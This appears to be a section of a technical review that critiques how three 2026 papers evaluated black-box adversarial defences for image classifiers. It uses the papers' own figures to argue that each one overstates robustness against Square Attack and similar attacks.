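A reader can sometimes compare the numbers in a paper and see, without running any attack, that its evaluation overstates robustness. Three evaluations from 2026 are examples, each testing a defence from the earlier sections: Dashed Line Defense, which rewrites the margin by a fixed rule; Random Logit Scaling, which multiplies the logits by a new random factor for each query; and Gradient Confusion Defense, which shapes the returned probabilities to misdirect the attacker. Fu and colleagues presented the first at the AISTATS conference in May, and Dashtbani and colleagues published the second in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

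The settings determine which numbers are comparable, so they come first. All three papers allow changes of up to 0.05 in their main tests, but they differ in other ways:

| | Dashed Line Defense | Random Logit Scaling | Gradient Confusion Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure reported | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Attack success rate |
| Images per test | 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1,000 |
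| Query limit | 2,500 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Networks in the adaptive tests | Three, on ImageNet | ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/16, on ImageNet |

All three papers also compare their defence with AAA, the earlier score-rewriting defence, but they don't all use the same interval length for it. Fu and colleagues kept the original length of 6. Javeri and colleagues used 4, as did Dashtbani and colleagues, who took the value from the official code. Shorter intervals weakened Dashed Line Defense, which also works in intervals, so AAA may look weaker in the two papers that used 4 than it would at 6.

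### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues attacked three networks with Square Attack and three modified versions of it. One version switches direction when progress stalls. Another accepts a worse candidate half the time, and the last uses simulated annealing. The table gives accuracy under attack without and with the defence:

| Version of Square Attack | WideResNet-50: without | with | RegNet-Y: without | with | MaxViT-T: without | with |
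|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 72.3% | 3.1% | 76.4% | 15.1% | 91.0% |
| Switching direction | 5.9% | 71.9% | 6.9% | 77.7% | 39.1% | 90.9% |
| Accepting half of worse candidates | 36.4% | 64.8% | 32.4% | 69.4% | 56.7% | 84.2% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 60.9% | 61.5% | 66.3% | 78.0% | 81.4% |

Simulated annealing lowers the defended networks' accuracy the most, so the paper reports 60.9% on WideResNet-50, 66.3% on RegNet-Y and 81.4% on MaxViT-T as the worst cases. But the same attack leaves the undefended WideResNet-50 at 58.1%, while ordinary Square Attack reduces it to 1.6%. Most of the 60.9% is therefore due to the attack being weak. Under simulated annealing, the defence adds only 2.8 points on WideResNet-50, 4.8 on RegNet-Y and 3.4 on MaxViT-T. Each figure comes from a single run on 1,000 images, so gaps of three or four points could be chance.

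The annealing settings, which the paper gives in an appendix, explain why the attack is so weak. If a candidate raises the returned margin by Δ, the attack accepts it with probability

exp(−Δ / T)

Here T is a search temperature, unrelated to the softmax temperature. It starts at 25 and shrinks by 0.3% per round. At the start, the attack has a 96% chance of accepting a candidate that raises the margin by 1. This chance falls to 84% after 500 rounds, 45% after 1,000 and 3% after 1,500. If the attack rejects 20 candidates in a row, T goes back to 25. The attack rejects many candidates when T is low, so it probably resets often at that stage.

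For much of its budget, the attack therefore moves at random between patterns of squares until one happens to fool the network. It makes little use of the scores, so falsifying them has little effect. The WideResNet-50 results for all the defences in the paper fit this explanation. Under simulated annealing, accuracy stays between 55.9% and 61.9% whether the network has no defence, added image noise, AAA or Dashed Line Defense. Under ordinary Square Attack, it ranges from 1.6% to 73.4%.

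The appendix repeats the tests with a limit on the overall length of the change (ℓ2) and 1,500 queries. The gaps under simulated annealing nearly disappear:

| Network | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 69.8% | 70.6% |
| RegNet-Y | 74.0% | 75.1% |
| MaxViT-T | 81.6% | 81.5% |

Fu and colleagues say they chose the annealing settings to favour the attacker. If they tuned these settings on defended networks, the tuning would have favoured settings that make the search disregard the scores, since following falsified scores misleads it. Testing each choice on the undefended network as well would have revealed the problem. The usual comparison between an adaptive attack and the plain one doesn't reveal it, because annealing beats ordinary Square Attack on the defended networks.

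Because the defence preserves labels, the same results cap robust accuracy much lower, at 1.6% on WideResNet-50, 3.1% on RegNet-Y and 15.1% on MaxViT-T.

The paper also describes its worst case as a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. Its own figures contradict this for the recommended version of the defence, because a defender facing simulated annealing would do slightly better with the linear version of AAA, which keeps 61.9%, 68.5% and 82.2% accuracy on the three networks. The linear version would be a poor choice overall, since the switching attack cuts its accuracy to 22.2% on WideResNet-50. Annealing hardly distinguishes it from the recommended version, which doesn't have this weakness.

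Even the worst-case accuracy under score-based attacks may be lower than reported, because the paper gives the result of each attack separately. On MaxViT-T, the four attacks broke 9.0%, 9.1%, 15.8% and 18.6% of the images. An attacker who tried all four would leave between 47.5% and 81.4% accuracy, depending on how much the sets of broken images overlap.

The evaluation still supports a useful, narrower result: under the switching attack on WideResNet-50, Dashed Line Defense keeps 71.9% accuracy, compared with 36.8% for the sine version of AAA. Fu and colleagues also reported how every attack performed on the undefended networks. Many papers leave out this control, and without it readers could not have seen that annealing was weak.

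### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues tested their defence against an attacker who averages repeated answers to remove the noise. With ten repeats per image and up to 10,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded on 55.48% of images. Elsewhere in the paper, ordinary Square Attack without repeats reaches 59.85% with the same query limit, so the averaging attack appears to be weaker than the ordinary one, although it was meant to be stronger.

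The tests differ in two respects, the images and the number of rounds. The table collects the results for Square Attack on the ResNet-18, with the random factor drawn from 0.5 to 10 (narrow) or 0.5 to 1,000 (wide):

| Images | Repeats per image | Rounds allowed | Success, narrow range | Success, wide range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 59.85% | 43.05% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 69.3% | 53.0% |
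| 2,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 40.48% | 36.34% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 50.50% | 41.22% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 55.48% | 42.53% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 400 | 62.45% | 75.73% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 72.20% | 70.13% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 74.07% | 73.24% |

The adaptive test on 2,000 images stops every attack after 1,000 rounds, so the attack without repeats gets 1,000 queries while the one with ten repeats gets 10,000. The rise in success from 40.48% to 55.48% therefore reflects both averaging and extra queries. In a further test in the appendix, success without averaging rises from 51.30% at 1,000 queries to 56.41% at 10,000. Extra queries alone add about 5 points there, so averaging probably accounts for most of the 15-point rise.

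The images, or some unreported detail of the set-up, matter even more. Without repeats, the attack's success rate with 1,000 queries is 40.48% in one test and 51.30% in the other. With 10,000 queries it is 56.41%, 59.85% or 69.3%, depending on the test. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than four or five points with samples of this size. We can't conclude from 55.48% and 59.85% that averaging weakens the attack, but 55.48% is clearly not the worst case, since success reached 69.3% in one test.

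The appendix results that average over more repeats are more damaging. The main text says that the defence still lowers the attacker's success by at least about 45 percentage points, which is roughly right for up to ten repeats. With 100 repeats and the narrow range, the attack succeeds on 74.07% of images, so the reduction is 26 points.

Success seems to level off between 50 and 100 repeats, but that doesn't mean averaging has reached its limit, because the query budget also restricts the attack. The appendix lists 500 rounds for 10,000 queries at 100 repeats per round, but the correct number is 100 rounds. On the undefended network, Square Attack needed 115 queries on average. Even if averaging removed all the noise, an attack that needed 115 rounds would take 11,500 queries at 100 repeats, so many images would survive because the budget ran out. The same problem appears in the results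 for the weaker of two image-noise defences, where the attack succeeded on 96.97% of images with 25 repeats but only 83.69% with 100.

Dashtbani and colleagues also argue that a wider range of factors forces the attacker to use more repeats. This holds up to ten repeats, but with 25 the wide range is weaker, at 75.73% compared with 62.45% for the narrow range. With 50 or 100 repeats, the two ranges are within about two points of each other. This agrees with the earlier calculation that widening the range adds little noise relative to the average logit gap.

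The reported query counts for averaging also look wrong. With ten repeats and the narrow range, successful attacks took 5,164 queries on average, which is 516 rounds. With 25 repeats they took 974 queries, or 39 rounds. Better averages should speed up the search, but hardly by a factor of 13. If the first count was accidentally multiplied by the number of repeats twice, the true figure would be 52 rounds. The same correction would reduce the figure for five repeats, 1,287 queries, to 51 rounds. This explanation is a guess, but until someone checks the code, these averages are poor evidence that adaptive attacks need many queries.

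The comparison with AAA has a gap too. The paper reports that Random Logit Scaling does better than AAA even when the attack on AAA is not adaptive, but its comparison includes only the wide range. The main results supply the missing figures for ordinary Square Attack:

| Network | AAA, sine | Scaling, narrow | Scaling, wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 45.80% | 59.85% | 43.05% |
| VGG-16 | 27.05% | 34.42% | 21.56% |
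| WideResNet-28-10 | 46.40% | 58.74% | 41.38% |
| ResNet-50 | 57.20% | 59.55% | 48.52% |

With the narrow range, which distorts confidence less, the defence does worse than AAA on all four networks, but it does better than AAA against SignHunter, the other attack in the comparison. In the appendix test with different query limits, even the wide range does only about as well as AAA at 10,000 queries, with success rates of 46.17% and 46.21%.

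The paper's comparison with earlier noise defences is sounder. Dashtbani and colleagues gave the attacker the same number of repeats against each defence, and the attack's success rate was lowest against their own defence in every comparison, including those at 25, 50 and 100 repeats. They also published the results for these larger numbers of repeats, although those results weaken their case.

### Gradient Confusion Defense

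Javeri and colleagues compared three defences on ViT-B/16 using two adaptive versions of Square Attack: averaging over ten repeats, and the Pendulum attack, which switches direction when it stalls. For each defence, they took the higher success rate as the worst case. This leaves out ordinary Square Attack, which an adaptive attacker can still use. In the paper's main ImageNet results, it succeeds on 33.83% of images against Gradient Confusion Defense and 26.74% against AAA. Including it gives:

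| Defence | Averaging | Pendulum | Reported maximum | Maximum with ordinary Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, sine | 21.94% | 40.53% | 40.53% | 40.53% |
| Random Logit Scaling | 36.19% | 23.55% | 36.19% | at least 36.19% |
| Gradient Confusion Defense | 24.04% | 30.12% | 30.12% | 33.83% |

Gradient Confusion Defense still has the lowest maximum, but its lead over Random Logit Scaling could shrink from 6.1 points to 2.4. With 1,000 images, a difference of 2.4 points could easily be due to chance.

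Averaging can't help against Gradient Confusion Defense or AAA, because both always return the same scores for the same image. The "adaptive" attack uses ten queries per round to get the information that one would give, so a limit of 1,000 queries allows only 100 rounds. This makes it ordinary Square Attack with a tenth of the rounds, and it does worse than the ordinary attack by 9.8 points on Gradient Confusion Defense and 4.8 on AAA.

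The Pendulum attack also does worse than ordinary Square Attack against Gradient Confusion Defense. Pendulum was designed for a margin that rises and falls along a wave, so it probably wastes queries here by searching in the wrong direction. The comparison favours Gradient Confusion Defense because it was not tested against an attack suited to it, whereas AAA was tested against Pendulum and Random Logit Scaling against averaging.

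The limit of 1,000 queries also favours Random Logit Scaling, because an attacker who sends each query ten times gets only 100 rounds. In Dashtbani and colleagues' tests, the attack became much stronger with more repeats and ten times as many queries. Javeri and colleagues give no results above 1,000 queries for any defence, so we can't tell from their data whether the success rates would keep rising.

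The abstract and conclusion claim state-of-the-art robustness, but the results against ordinary attacks only partly support this. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, five of the six attacks had their lowest success rate against Gradient Confusion Defense. On ViT-B/16, AAA did better against three of the five attacks. Javeri and colleagues are more careful about the adaptive attacks, noting that averaging doesn't remove a fixed bias and that their measurements of the attacker's direction don't prove why the defence did better. They also chose ViT-B/16 for the adaptive test, although their defence had not done especially well on it.

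### The missing attack families

None of the three evaluations included a decision-based or transfer attack. Fu and colleagues used only versions of Square Attack. Dashtbani and colleagues ran six attacks and Javeri and colleagues ran four, all of which use the model's output scores. Each paper discusses decision-based attacks and places them outside its scope.

Dashtbani and colleagues justify this by saying that decision-based attacks need thousands of queries, but their own limit is 10,000 queries. In the CIFAR-10 test described earlier, RayS broke 99.8% of images with an average of 793 queries and a smaller perturbation budget than theirs. The networks differ, but RayS would probably break nearly every image within their limit.

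The 1,000-query limit in Javeri and colleagues' Gradient Confusion Defense paper makes this harder for RayS but may not prevent it. In the same RayS test, half of the successful attacks needed no more than 344 queries. The paper reports a success rate of at most 38.59% for any attack on the defended CIFAR-10 network. If RayS performed similarly on that network, it would succeed more often than every attack in the paper, without using the model's scores.

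Leaving out transfer attacks matters most for the ImageNet tests, which all used publicly available pretrained networks. An attacker could download the same weights, run an attack without the defence and submit the resulting images to the defended model. The undefended success rates, such as 97.90% for Square Attack on ViT-B/16, show how well this would work. A service with private weights would be harder to attack this way, and measuring how much harder requires testing with a different surrogate model.

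Adding a decision-based attack would take little compute. None of the three defences changes the predicted label, so one RayS run on an undefended network gives the result for all three defended versions of it. The table lists this experiment only for Gradient Confusion Defense, because the other two have specific weaknesses that a score-based attack could test directly.

| Defence | What the paper claims | What its data support | The experiment that would settle most |
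|---|---|---|---|
| Dashed Line Defense | Strong protection even under worst-case adaptive attacks | It resists direction switching much better than AAA. The reported worst case mostly measures a weak attack. | Square Attack using the true margin, calculated from the returned one |
| Random Logit Scaling | Better protection than earlier noise defences and AAA, including under averaging | It beats the noise defences at every number of repeats tested, but averaging still breaks about three quarters of images. Only the wide range beats AAA under ordinary Square Attack. | Square Attack using the ratio of logit gaps, which cancels the random factor |
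| Gradient Confusion Defense | State-of-the-art robustness that holds under adaptive attacks | It has the lowest maximum of three defences on one network at 1,000 queries, but faced no attack designed for it. | RayS on the undefended network, with results at 1,000 and 10,000 queries |
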